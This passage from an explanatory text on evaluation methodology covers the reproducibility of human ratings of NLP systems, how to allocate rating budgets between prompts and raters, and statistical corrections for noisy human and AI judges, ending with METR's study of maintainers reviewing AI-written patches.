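To measure whether findings are reproduced, the shared tasks count how many pairs of systems rank in the same order in both evaluations. The same tests work without raters, and *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) applies three of them to automatic scores.

The tests can give very different answers about one reproduction. In a study of software that writes questions and answers about children's stories, five people rated readability from 1 to 5, and five new people later did the same:

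| | Original | Reproduction | CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 36 |
| Written by people | 4.95 | 4.38 | 16 |

The scores fell by 0.57 to 0.94 points, so they no longer support a claim that the new system's text is nearly perfect. But all three pairs kept their order, and the new system's lead over the older one changed little, from 0.63 to 0.71. Stricter raters would produce this pattern, as in the invented example.

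The reverse can happen when two systems are almost tied. If A beats B by 4.05 to 4.00 in one study and loses by 3.98 to 4.02 in the next, both values of CV\* are below 3, but the studies disagree about which system is better. Belz and colleagues have never seen excellent CV\* values together with terrible correlations, perhaps because few of the studies compared systems this close.

### Results up to 2025

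In five of the eight reproductions in the latest round, every pair of systems kept its order:

| What the raters judged | Mean CV\* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (two reproductions) | 4.1 | 6 of 6, both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept after a change of style | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
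| Overall quality of summaries (two reproductions) | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The count of pairs treats a reversal between two nearly tied systems like any other reversal. In the study of style changes, four of the six systems originally scored between 85.3 and 86.8 out of 100, and four of the nine pairs that changed order were pairs of these systems. The other five all involved one system, which fell from 90 to 46 and from first place to last. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) ran this reproduction, reported in *ReproHum #0669-08*, and tried to imitate the original conditions closely.

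The rounds from 2023 to 2025 together cover 26 sets of ratings. By the bands above, eight had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. These figures probably overstate the reproducibility of human evaluation as a whole, because the project could include only studies that were well documented or whose authors answered their email.

Studies with more raters tended to have a lower CV\*. Studies in which raters compared outputs also averaged a lower CV\* (16.4) than those in which raters scored each output separately (23.1). The two worst results came from asking raters to count things, such as redundant phrases. The project did not assign these designs at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. But there is reason to expect comparisons to be more reproducible. In the two most reproducible studies of 2025, raters picked the better or worse outputs from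 those shown, so a strict rater could not mark every system down.

### A detector of translation errors

*With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated an evaluation of software that highlights passages where a machine translation may have added something to the original text or left something out. In the original study, two linguists each judged about 700 highlighted passages in English–German translations. They decided whether each passage was translated correctly and then picked a reason from a list.

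Even with good documentation, the team couldn't run the study without the original authors' help. The rating interface was a modified version of a free program that had since changed, and some of the components it needed no longer existed. Luckily, the authors had kept a working copy of the whole set-up. Their analysis script had a bug that dropped some passages when a sentence contained more than one, but this affected less than 4% of the data.

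The new raters were two students in Germany, whereas the original pair had worked in Zurich. The figures below show how often the software was right:

| The highlighted passage really contained | Original | Reproduction | CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An addition | 2.3% | 2.0% | 16 |
| Any error (passages flagged as additions) | 7.4% | 6.8% | 9 |
| An omission | 36.3% | 14.2% | 87 |
| Any error (passages flagged as omissions) | 39.4% | 22.1% | 56 |

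Plátek and colleagues state that three of the four CV\* values lie between 15 and 20. But the values they print for the two omission rows, 19.56 and 15.34, are the standard deviations in percentage points. Dividing these by the means and applying the small-sample correction gives the CV\* values of 87 and 56 in the table. Reproducibility was therefore good to medium for additions and far into the poor range for omissions.

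The original pair of raters confirmed 221 omissions and the new pair 87. Most of the drop came from one answer on the list of reasons, that the translation was wrong because it left out something trivial or easy to infer. The original pair chose it 107 times and the new pair 7 times. Omissions of important information fell only from 114 to 80. The new raters were much more likely to call a translation correct and note that something trivial was missing (103 uses, up from 25). The two pairs seem to have disagreed mainly about whether leaving out an unimportant word counts as an error.

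Neither the agreement within each pair of raters nor the original study's margin of error indicated this. On whether a passage was correct, Cohen's kappa was 0.53 between the original raters and 0.60 between the new ones. The original study's interval for omissions, 32.6% to 40.2%, accounts for the chance selection of passages but not the choice of raters.

All three original findings roughly held. The software was still better at detecting omissions than additions, although the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. Many highlighted passages still contained another kind of error, and differences in sentence structure still caused many of the false alarms. These findings are loose claims about direction, so they could hold even though the main figure fell by more than half.

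### Definitions of scientific terms

Another original study compared three systems that write definitions of scientific terms. Two raters scored the fluency of the definitions from 1 to 4, and two partner laboratories each repeated this with two new raters. In one laboratory, the results supported the same hypotheses as the original, although the new raters agreed with each other less than the original pair had. In the other, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024, *ReproHum #0033-3*) found that the systems scored lower but performed much the same relative to each other. The mean CV\* across the three studies was 26.9, which counts as medium.

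Lower agreement between raters doesn't necessarily overturn a hypothesis about which system is better, as long as the disagreements don't favour any system. But a study with two raters can't show whether those two are typical, so the first laboratory collected ratings from eight more people. Ten raters make 45 possible pairs, which a researcher can compare to see how much the result depends on which two people the study hired.

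The same original study also asked two raters whether each definition contained a factual error, and here the finding disappeared:

| Definitions in which both raters found an error | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 16% | 57% |
| System 2 | 33% | 51% |
| System 3 | 67% | 54% |

The share of System 3's definitions with reported errors went down in the reproduction, whereas a stricter pair of raters would have found more errors for every system. The two pairs reached different conclusions about the systems, although the raters within each pair agreed with each other fairly well. On average, exactly one of the two raters reported an error in 20% of the definitions in the original and 24% in the reproduction.

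### Why a failed reproduction does not show the cause

When a repeated evaluation gives a different result, any difference between the studies could be the cause, and the original result may be the unusual one. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that identical experiments can disagree because of the particular items or raters sampled, or because of poor experimental practice. They recommend systematic reviews that combine several comparable studies, which hardly exist yet in this field.

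A reproduction can succeed even when its procedure differs from the original. In the 2025 study of overall summary quality, raters gave the better of two summaries rank 1 and the other rank 2, or gave both rank 1 if they were identical. The two average ranks therefore add up to 3 minus the share of ties. They add up to 2.95 in the original and in one reproduction, but to 2.60 in the other, which implies ties in about 40% of comparisons instead of 5%. The laboratory with more ties confirmed the original ranking, while the other reversed it by 0.03, a margin too small to favour either system.

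For the studies with conflicting results, Belz and colleagues also gave the task to AI models, using as many different models as there had been human raters per item. On factual errors in definitions, the models ranked the systems as the original raters had, and Belz and colleagues consider the original result more likely to be right. They add that the new raters may have been an unusual sample. The models' rankings are weak evidence, because different models can make the same errors. In the study of style changes, the rankings did not settle which human result was right.

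Finding the cause of variation requires changing one condition at a time. Belz illustrates this with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings of the ring ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, with a CV\* of 2.6. The four newest weighings, made by one person on two sets of scales, had a CV\* of 0.5. For weighings on the same scales, it was 0.1 or less. Most of the variation came from the museum cleaning the ring in 1991, and differences between the scales added a little.

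The noise in an evaluation can be broken down in the same way, starting with a repeat by the original raters. If system A's average falls by 0.5 points in the invented example, occasion noise can't be the reason, because it would rarely move the average by more than 0.12. Switching to four new raters could easily cause such a fall, so there would be no reason to suspect the laboratory or its instructions. To test whether they had an effect, the first laboratory would have to hire several new groups of raters and check whether the second laboratory's result lies outside the range of theirs. Simulated repetitions, which resample the existing ratings to see how stable a ranking is, can't show a laboratory's influence because every rating comes from the same laboratory.

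*ReproHum #0927-03* reports a failed attempt to reproduce an evaluation of how fluently a language model continued a text. The new raters chose "equal fluency" less often than the original raters and more often preferred one of the responses. The researchers had no access to the original raters or their individual answers, so they could not check whether those people would still give the same ratings. Instead, they recruited a broader range of people, collected ratings from their own participants at different times, and tried a different definition of fluency. These tests can show which conditions affect the new ratings, but without the original raters they can't establish which condition caused the difference from the original study.

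## Deciding how many prompts, raters and repeats to pay for

A company that can afford 400 ratings per system could collect one rating for each of 400 items, or four ratings for each of 100. Published advice conflicts. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item, so that the budget covers as many items as possible. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. Both recommendations come from researchers at Google and rest on simulated studies, and they differ mainly because they answer different questions. Neither settles how many different people should do the rating, which can matter more than how many ratings each item gets.

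### One rating for each of many translations

Riley and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, most of them single sentences, from professional translators who marked errors under the MQM protocol. The segments came from 181 documents, translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The same three raters judged every system's translation of a given document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and checked how often two studies with the same design agreed about the systems.

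Their measure is *Stable Ranking Probability* (SRP):

SRP = pairs of studies in which the second keeps every significant ordering from the first / all pairs of studies

Suppose the first study finds that A is significantly better than B and C significantly better than D. The second study must also rank A above B and C above D, though its differences needn't be significant. If it ranks D even slightly above C, the pair of studies fails, even if A is still above B. Riley and colleagues chose this strict measure because many of the systems differed so much that almost any study would rank them correctly, and these easy comparisons dominate ordinary rank correlations. A very weak design could still get a high SRP, since a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically. This probably had little effect here, because almost every simulated study detected the large differences.

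The researchers compared one rating per translation with two while keeping the total number of ratings the same, so the double-rated studies covered half as many documents. The single-rated studies were consistently more stable in both language pairs. The researchers had only three ratings per translation, so they could not test larger numbers. They also warn that results might differ with less experienced raters or other tasks, and that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

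### A hundred ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, compare two artificial models that try to rate items as people do. Their simulator works in four steps:

1. It fits curves to a real dataset, describing the items' average ratings and how widely the ratings of each item spread.
2. It draws *N* artificial items from these curves, with *K* human ratings for each.
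3. Model A draws *K* ratings per item from the same distribution as the people, which makes it an ideal imitation of them. Model B does the same after a random shift in each item's average, anywhere between −ε and +ε.
4. The simulator measures which model is closer to the people, and how often a difference that large would appear if the two models' ratings were mixed together. This gives a p-value.

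The researchers looked for the smallest total number of human ratings, *N* items × *K* ratings per item, that brought the p-value below 0.05. They used seven datasets, most of them about offensive or abusive language. With ε = 0.1 and a measure based on the distance between the model's and the people's average rating of each item, the required total ranged from 2,000 to 100,000. The best *K* was 100 for six datasets and 10 for the seventh. Some of the real datasets have fewer ratings than the simulation required. A collection of tweets about Brexit has 6,720 ratings (1,120 items with six ratings each), but the required total was 100,000. Others have more than enough ratings in total but too few per item. A collection of possibly toxic comments has five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, while the required total was only 2,000, with 100 per item.

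In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) adapted the simulator to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In this version, model B follows the human raters' distribution of labels, with a share ε of random noise mixed in. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed at most 1,000 total ratings, usually with more than ten per item.

Neither team checked its results by collecting new ratings. The simulators also don't account for who gave each rating, and they increase the numbers of model and human responses together.

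### Average scores need more outputs

In the invented example, the variance of a system's average has a part that comes from the outputs (0.80) and a part that comes from the ratings (1.00, made up of stable taste and occasion noise). Setting severity aside, a budget of *B* ratings with *K* ratings per output gives

variance = (*K* × output variance + rating variance) / *B*

With 400 ratings and one per output, the variance is 1.80 / 400, or 0.0045, which gives a standard error of 0.067 points. With four per output, the variance is 4.20 / 400, or 0.0105, and the standard error is 0.102 points. *K* appears only in the numerator, so one rating per output is always best as long as new outputs cost nothing.

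The advantage is smaller when the company compares two systems on the same prompts and the prompts are equally hard for both. The standard error of the difference is then 0.077 with one rating per output and 0.095 with four. If the company wants conclusions only about its stored outputs, the output variance no longer adds to the standard error, and only the total number of ratings matters.

Extra ratings of the same output also have limited value. Even a noise-free rating would be worth only 1.80 / 0.80, or 2.25, ordinary ratings of different outputs. Wei and Jia estimated this ratio at between 1.5 and 2.5 for four years of translation evaluations. Three ratings of one translation therefore give less information about a system's average than single ratings of three translations, however well the three raters agree.

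### Matching people's opinions item by item

In the simulator of Homan and colleagues, model B's shifts go up for some items and down for others, so they nearly cancel in the average. Comparing average scores would show almost no difference between A and B, however many ratings were used. The simulator tests which model reproduces people's opinions of each item, so the researcher has to know those opinions. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, the share who do so in a sample has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points with ten raters and 10 points with 100.

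A simplified calculation shows how the number of ratings matters. Suppose people's ratings of one item have a variance σ² of 1.40, as in the invented example, and model B is off by δ = 0.5 points on every item, in a random direction. Each model gives *K* responses per item, and its score is the squared distance between its average and the people's average. Model A's expected lead is δ², or 0.25. If the noise follows a bell curve, the variance of the measured lead is

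(8δ²σ² + 12σ⁴/*K*) / *B*

With 1,000 human ratings, the lead is 1.5 times its standard error for *K* = 1, 3.5 times for *K* = 10 and 4.5 times for *K* = 100. More ratings per item help less going from *K* = 10 to *K* = 100 than going from *K* = 1 to *K* = 10.

However, much of this benefit comes from averaging out the randomness in the models' responses. If each model always gave the same answer, the variance would be 4δ²σ² / *B*, and the number of human ratings per item would make no difference. Extra model responses usually cost far less than extra human ratings, so a researcher could run the models many times and collect only one human rating per item. This works for squared distances between averages, but measures that compare the whole spread of opinion still need several people per item.

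### Majority labels are an exception

A majority label might also seem to require many raters. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, the majority among five raters will get it wrong 32% of the time. But the results of Pandita and colleagues mostly contradict this idea. The table lists the best number of ratings per item for ε = 0.3, with the total number of ratings needed in brackets:

| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins |
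|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 1 (2,500) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 3 | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 20 (1,000) |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2 | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 60 (2,500) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 5 | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 1 (250) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 12 | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 80 (500) |

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the human raters' most common label. *Total variation* compares the model's share of each label with the raters' share, so a model that answers "toxic" 70% of the time is penalised if only 60% of raters do. *Wins* counts the items on which one model's total variation is lower than the other's.

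The accuracy metric worked best with one or two ratings per item on four of the five datasets. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove why for two classifiers and two possible labels in *Don't Label Twice*. Suppose one classifier is 5 points more accurate than the other, and each rater gives the correct label 80% of the time. With one label per item, the expected measured lead is 3.0 points. The majority label of three raters is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected lead to 4.0 points. But on the same budget, single labels cover three times as many items, which reduces the noise by 42%. The lead is therefore about 31% larger relative to the noise when each item has one label.

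The proof applies to sufficiently large budgets, and Dorner and Hardt found no exceptions in a numerical search of nearly five billion smaller cases. They note that several labels per item can be better when new items are expensive, when a classifier's exact error rate matters more than its rank, or when label errors favour the worse classifier. They leave tasks with more than two possible labels as an open problem, and the last row of the table suggests that these can behave differently. With 12 options, one person's answer often differs from the most common one.

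That last row also shows a weakness of the simulations. A total of 250 ratings with 240 per item leaves only one tweet, too few for a benchmark anyone would trust. The curves fitted to this dataset give nearly every tweet the same mix of answers, so adding tweets has little benefit in the simulations.

Even for total variation, more ratings per item do not always help. In simulations based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, the ideal model beat its rival on total variation in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. On accuracy, it won 86%, 65% and 23% of runs. With 250 ratings per item there were only ten items, so many of the accuracy comparisons probably ended in a tie.

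*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also concludes that the best allocation depends on the objective. The remaining conflict is fairly small, since Riley and colleagues' advice suits rankings by average score, and Korn and Welty themselves recommend more items for comparisons with a majority vote. Korn and Welty's figure of more than ten raters is for benchmarks that measure the spread of opinion.

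*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether AI judges agree with a panel of people well enough to replace a human rater, and shows how the number of items and the number of human ratings per item affect the verdict. Judges that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100. In six cases, though, all of them close calls, a judge failed with three human ratings per item and passed with ten.

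None of these simulations separates lasting differences of opinion from occasion noise. In the invented example, half of the variance of 1.40 between people's ratings of one output is occasion noise. A benchmark that rewards a model for matching the full spread would partly reward it for imitating the raters' inconsistency. Even with ten raters per item, researchers can't measure that inconsistency unless some raters rate the same item twice.

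### When the same people rate many items

The simulators above treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice a few people rate many items, and each person's habits affect all of their ratings. In the invented example, raters' lasting preferences for one system's style, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, raised the standard error of A's lead from 0.095 to 0.138. If A leads by 0.25 points, a calculation that ignores which rater gave each rating produces a p-value of about 0.008, when it should be about 0.07.

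*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, published in May 2026 by the same team as *Forest vs Tree*, measures this effect by resampling real ratings. A *multi-level bootstrap* creates a new dataset by randomly drawing items and then raters, each with replacement. One version draws a single group of raters and uses their ratings of all the items, so a strict rater stays strict throughout. Another draws new raters separately for each item, so a rater's strictness no longer carries over from one item to the next. For the toxicity data, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, a third version draws batches first and keeps the raters together within each batch.

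| Data and measure | Raters drawn anew for each item | Raters kept together |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy, 5,000 ratings | p = 0.019 | p = 0.045 |
| DICES, accuracy, smaller difference between models | 25,000 ratings needed | Not significant even with 50,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings needed | 2,500 ratings needed |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings needed | 1,000 ratings needed |

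These figures may understate the problem for human-rated chatbots. The simulated worse model differs from the better one by random changes to individual responses, so no rater has a lasting preference for either model. The study also had to draw repeatedly from limited pools, such as the 123 people who rated DICES.

The same problem arises in online advertising. If 10,000 users view 1,000 ads a total of 100,000 times, treating the views as independent observations greatly overstates how much the researcher knows (*Social Influence in Social Advertising*, 2012). *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) found that ignoring the dependence between observations that shared a customer or product made variance estimates too small by factors of 3 to 954 in one dataset. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) reports that resampling only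 users gave intervals that were too narrow when a treatment affected items differently, while resampling both users and items gave intervals that were slightly too wide. In an evaluation, the researcher should likewise resample both prompts and raters, though with only four raters the result will be rough.

### Three raters and eight emoji systems

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) show what can happen with too few raters by re-examining their own published benchmark. The benchmark compared eight AI models that summarise a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' emojis for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings.

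Sadab and Sakhawat found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models when they compared scores sentence by sentence, but none when they treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters. The raters disagreed about which models were better, and removing one rater could move Claude-3-Haiku from third place to first or last. One rater strongly favoured longer strings of emojis, adding 0.33 points per emoji, while another showed no clear preference for length.

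Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three raters could never reach a reliability of 0.8, however many sentences they rated, because the variance of raters' preferences between models shrinks only with the number of raters. They estimate that reaching 0.8 with 290 sentences would take 27 raters.

Even 27 is probably too low, because the estimate treats the observed variance between the eight models' averages, about 0.012, as a real difference in quality. With three raters, the raters' conflicting preferences alone would produce a variance of about 0.023. When the variance between models is estimated from mean squares, it is negative, so the data give no basis for calculating how many raters would be enough.

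### Assigning outputs and adjusting scores

When each output gets only one rating, the choice of rater matters. Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations to raters. Giving one rater all systems' translations of the same document roughly doubled SRP for English–German, compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less.

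In the invented example, four raters share the work of rating one output per system on each of 100 prompts, and each output gets one rating. If the same rater judges both answers to a prompt, the rater's severity cancels out and the standard error of A's lead is 0.155. If each output goes to a random rater, one system may get more of the strict raters, and the standard error rises to 0.173, the same increase as losing a fifth of the prompts would cause. Using the same rater also cancels any dislike that affects both answers equally, such as a dislike of medical topics.

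Rotating the groups of raters keeps the results for any one part of the benchmark from depending on a single group's tastes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), an earlier translation study, assigned documents in turn to all 20 possible groups of three raters from a pool of six. Each rater judged all ten systems' translations of the assigned documents in a separate random order, without knowing which system had produced which translation.

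The evidence on how evenly to divide work among raters is mixed. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares gave more stable rankings for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues point out that the English–Chinese raters agreed more than the English–German raters about the overall ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.85 against 0.69) but less about single documents. When one person rated nearly everything in a group of documents, the overall ranking hardly depended on which rater it was.

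Riley and colleagues still recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, which is sensible because a company rarely knows beforehand whether its raters agree about the systems. In the invented example, the four raters' preferences add 0.01 to the variance of A's lead if the shares are equal, but 0.021 if one rater does 70% of the work and the others do 10% each.

A company can also adjust the scores afterwards. *Z-score normalisation* subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores, then divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. A 5 from a strict rater with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0 becomes 1.6, while a 6 from a lenient rater with an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.4 becomes 1.0.

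This adjustment improved stability most when the assignment was poor, and more modestly when one rater judged all translations of a document. Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly. If each rater sees only one system, the adjustment erases any real difference between the systems, because every rater's average becomes zero. Normalised scores also can't be used to show that answers deserve at least a 5, and the adjustment does not remove a rater's preference for one system.

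### From a pilot to a budget

The company should begin by writing down the claim it wants to make, because different claims need different designs:

| Intended claim | Where the ratings should go |
|---|---|
| A is better than B on average | Many prompts, many raters, one rating per output |
| A model matches the majority label more often | Many items, usually with one label each |
| This particular answer is good enough | Several raters for that answer |
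| Customers are divided about this answer | Dozens of raters for that answer, some of whom rate it twice |

The next step is a pilot in which several raters score the same outputs, then score a random sample of them again. Dorner and Hardt recommend single labels for the main study, but they advise first collecting several labels for a small sample to find ambiguities in the task and improve the instructions. The pilot also provides estimates of the variance components. Kishore explains that in generalizability theory, estimating these components is called the *G-study*, and calculating how other designs would perform is called the *D-study*.

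A pilot with six raters gives only a rough estimate of their preferences between systems, so the company should plan for some disagreement even if the estimate is close to zero. It can then compare designs, as in the table. Each row has 1,600 ratings and uses the invented variances and the same 0.2-point preferences. The table assumes that raters have equal workloads, judge both answers to a prompt and find each prompt equally hard for both systems.

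| Prompts | Ratings per output | Raters in total | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 (four raters, twice each) | 4 | 0.131 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 0.120 |
| 800 | 1 | 4 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 4 | 16 | 0.084 |
| 800 | 1 | 16 | 0.074 |

With four raters, using eight times as many prompts reduces the standard error by only 13%. Hiring 16 raters for the original 100 prompts reduces it by 27% without any extra ratings. The company should therefore recruit more raters before it writes hundreds of new prompts, unless training each rater is very expensive.

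Prompts also cost money. If a new prompt costs as much as *c* ratings, the best number of ratings per output for estimating one system's average is roughly

√(*c* × rating variance / output variance)

If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as ten ratings, the best number of ratings per output is √(10 × 1.00 / 0.80), or about 3.5. Three or four would then be reasonable, even though one is best when prompts are free.

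Finally, the company should reserve about a tenth of the ratings for hidden repeats, because the pilot cannot show whether raters become less consistent during a longer study. With 160 repeats, the last design in the table would cover 720 prompts, and its standard error would rise only from 0.074 to 0.076. The company could then estimate the within-rater standard deviation of 0.84 points for the group as a whole, with a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.94. Each of the 16 raters would contribute only ten repeats, which is too few to identify the least consistent raters.

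## What reliability figures allow a benchmark to conclude

Random noise barely moves an average score, because errors in the two directions cancel, but it can bias a percentage. If a rater sometimes picks the wrong answer by accident, a system that wins 70% of its comparisons will appear to win fewer, and collecting more ratings won't correct this. Researchers have to work out how far noise has moved a win rate, pass rate or trend before they draw conclusions from it.

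### Win rates

Suppose system A gives the better answer to 70 of 100 prompts, and a rater picks the wrong answer 11.3% of the time, the error rate that corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. The rater will choose A on about 62 of the 70 prompts where A is better and on about 3 of the other 30, so A's measured win rate is about 65%. In general, with an error rate of *e*,

measured win rate − 50% = (1 − 2*e*) × (true win rate − 50%)

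| Flip rate | Measured, if the true win rate is 70% | Measured, if the true win rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.9% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| 40% | 58.9% | 52.2% |

Errors of this kind shrink a lead and make it harder to detect, but they never reverse it. With a flip rate of 20%, the company needs about two-thirds more comparisons to establish a narrow lead than it would with perfect raters.

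Dividing the measured lead by 1 − 2*e* recovers the true lead only if every pair has a better answer. Suppose the two answers are equally good on 40% of the prompts, and raters choose between them at random. On the rest, A's answer is better 70% of the time, and raters always pick the better one. The flip rate is again 20%, and A's measured win rate is 62%. If a tie counts as half a win, 62% is already correct, but the formula would raise it to 65.5%. The formula also assumes that raters err equally often in favour of each system, which is false if they mistake length for quality and one system writes longer answers.

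### Pass rates

Raters who accept or reject answers can make two kinds of error, which usually differ in frequency. Let *f* be the share of bad answers that they accept and *r* the share of good answers that they reject. Then

measured pass rate = (1 − *r*) × true pass rate + *f* × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving this for the true pass rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests:

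true pass rate = (measured pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *r*)

The denominator is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality.

The direction of the bias depends on how often the system is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI judge (a model that grades other models' outputs) that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The measured pass rate overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any system above that. A system that is never right could have a measured pass rate of 30%.

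The skimming rater from an earlier example misses 30% of serious flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 2% of sound answers. If 10% of a system's answers are flawed, the measured pass rate is 91.2%, close to the true 90%. But a system with flaws in 30% of its answers gets 77.6% instead of 70%. The measured gap between the systems is 13.6 points, which is the true gap of 20 points multiplied by the rater's *J* of 0.68.

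To use the correction, a researcher has to estimate *f* and *r* from a calibration set, a sample of answers with trusted labels. This adds uncertainty. If the judge grades *n* answers and the calibration set contains *b* bad and *g* good ones, the variance of the corrected pass rate is approximately

[measured × (1 − measured) / *n* + (1 − true)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *b* + true² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *g*] / *J*²

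Suppose an AI judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and *f* and *r* are estimated at 20% and 10% from labels for 50 bad and 50 good answers. The corrected pass rate is 57%, with a margin of error of 11 points. Treating the judge as perfect would give a margin of 3 points. Having the judge grade 10,000 answers would barely reduce the 11-point margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled answers.

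*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's labels for 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. The model labelled each pair as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs correctly. With these error rates, an apparent 10% of similar pairs becomes 8%, and an apparent 3% could consist entirely of false matches. The rate of false matches is itself uncertain, because three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. The researchers allow for this by redrawing both error rates, along with the papers, in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

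That assumption is risky when comparing systems, because a judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good answers from both systems but accepts 20% of A's bad answers and 40% of B's, because B sounds more confident. If 60% of A's answers and 50% of B's are good, the measured pass rates are 62% and 65%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for A gives 60% and 64%, so B still appears to be ahead, now by 4 points instead of 3. Recovering B's true rate of 50% requires the judge's error rates for B.

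Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using shared error rates for the two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, and the difference between them, before trusting any correction. A low *J* is a reason for caution whichever correction formula the researcher uses.

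### Trends

Errors that occur at the same rate for every release of a system flatten a trend, just as they shrink a lead. With the skimming rater, a true improvement of 10 percentage points a year would look like 6.8. Noise also makes the slope less certain. If the score of each release has an independent standard error σ, then

standard error of the slope = σ / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

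Suppose the company tests five releases of system A, three months apart, on the same 100 prompts. Four raters score each output once, and each prompt is equally hard for every release. If the same raters judge all five releases, the estimated yearly change in score has a standard error of 0.08 points. If the company hires four new raters for each release, differences in how severely they score raise the standard error to 0.41. An improvement of 0.5 points a year would be obvious with the same raters but easy to miss with new ones.

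Keeping the same raters brings a different risk, because any gradual change in their standards changes the slope. The company can check for this by mixing stored outputs from the first release into every later round.

### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

A March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, involves all of these problems. The software benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) solves a problem. METR asked whether the software's maintainers would accept the patches too. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

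To measure the noise in these decisions, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

In terms of the pass-rate formula, METR sets *r* to 32% and *f* to zero. This assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a patch that does not deserve it. It also treats the 68% as exact, although it comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR notes that its error bars leave this uncertainty out. Different assumptions give quite different results for the model with 34%:

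| Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 50% |
| 55% (bottom of the interval) | 0% | 62% |
| 81% (top of the interval) | 0% | 42% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |
| 50%, if maintainers are stricter with AI patches | 0% | 68% |

The 68% doesn't measure self-agreement, because the maintainers in the study were not necessarily the people who had merged the patches, and they worked without the automatic checks that normally run on new code. METR also repeated the review only for human patches that had passed the first time. In the earlier accept-or-reject table, the invented rater accepted 45 of the 70 answers (64%) that they had accepted before and 25 of the 130 (19%) that they had rejected. METR's data covers only the equivalent of the 70, so it cannot be used to estimate how often maintainers accept a patch that a previous review would have turned down.

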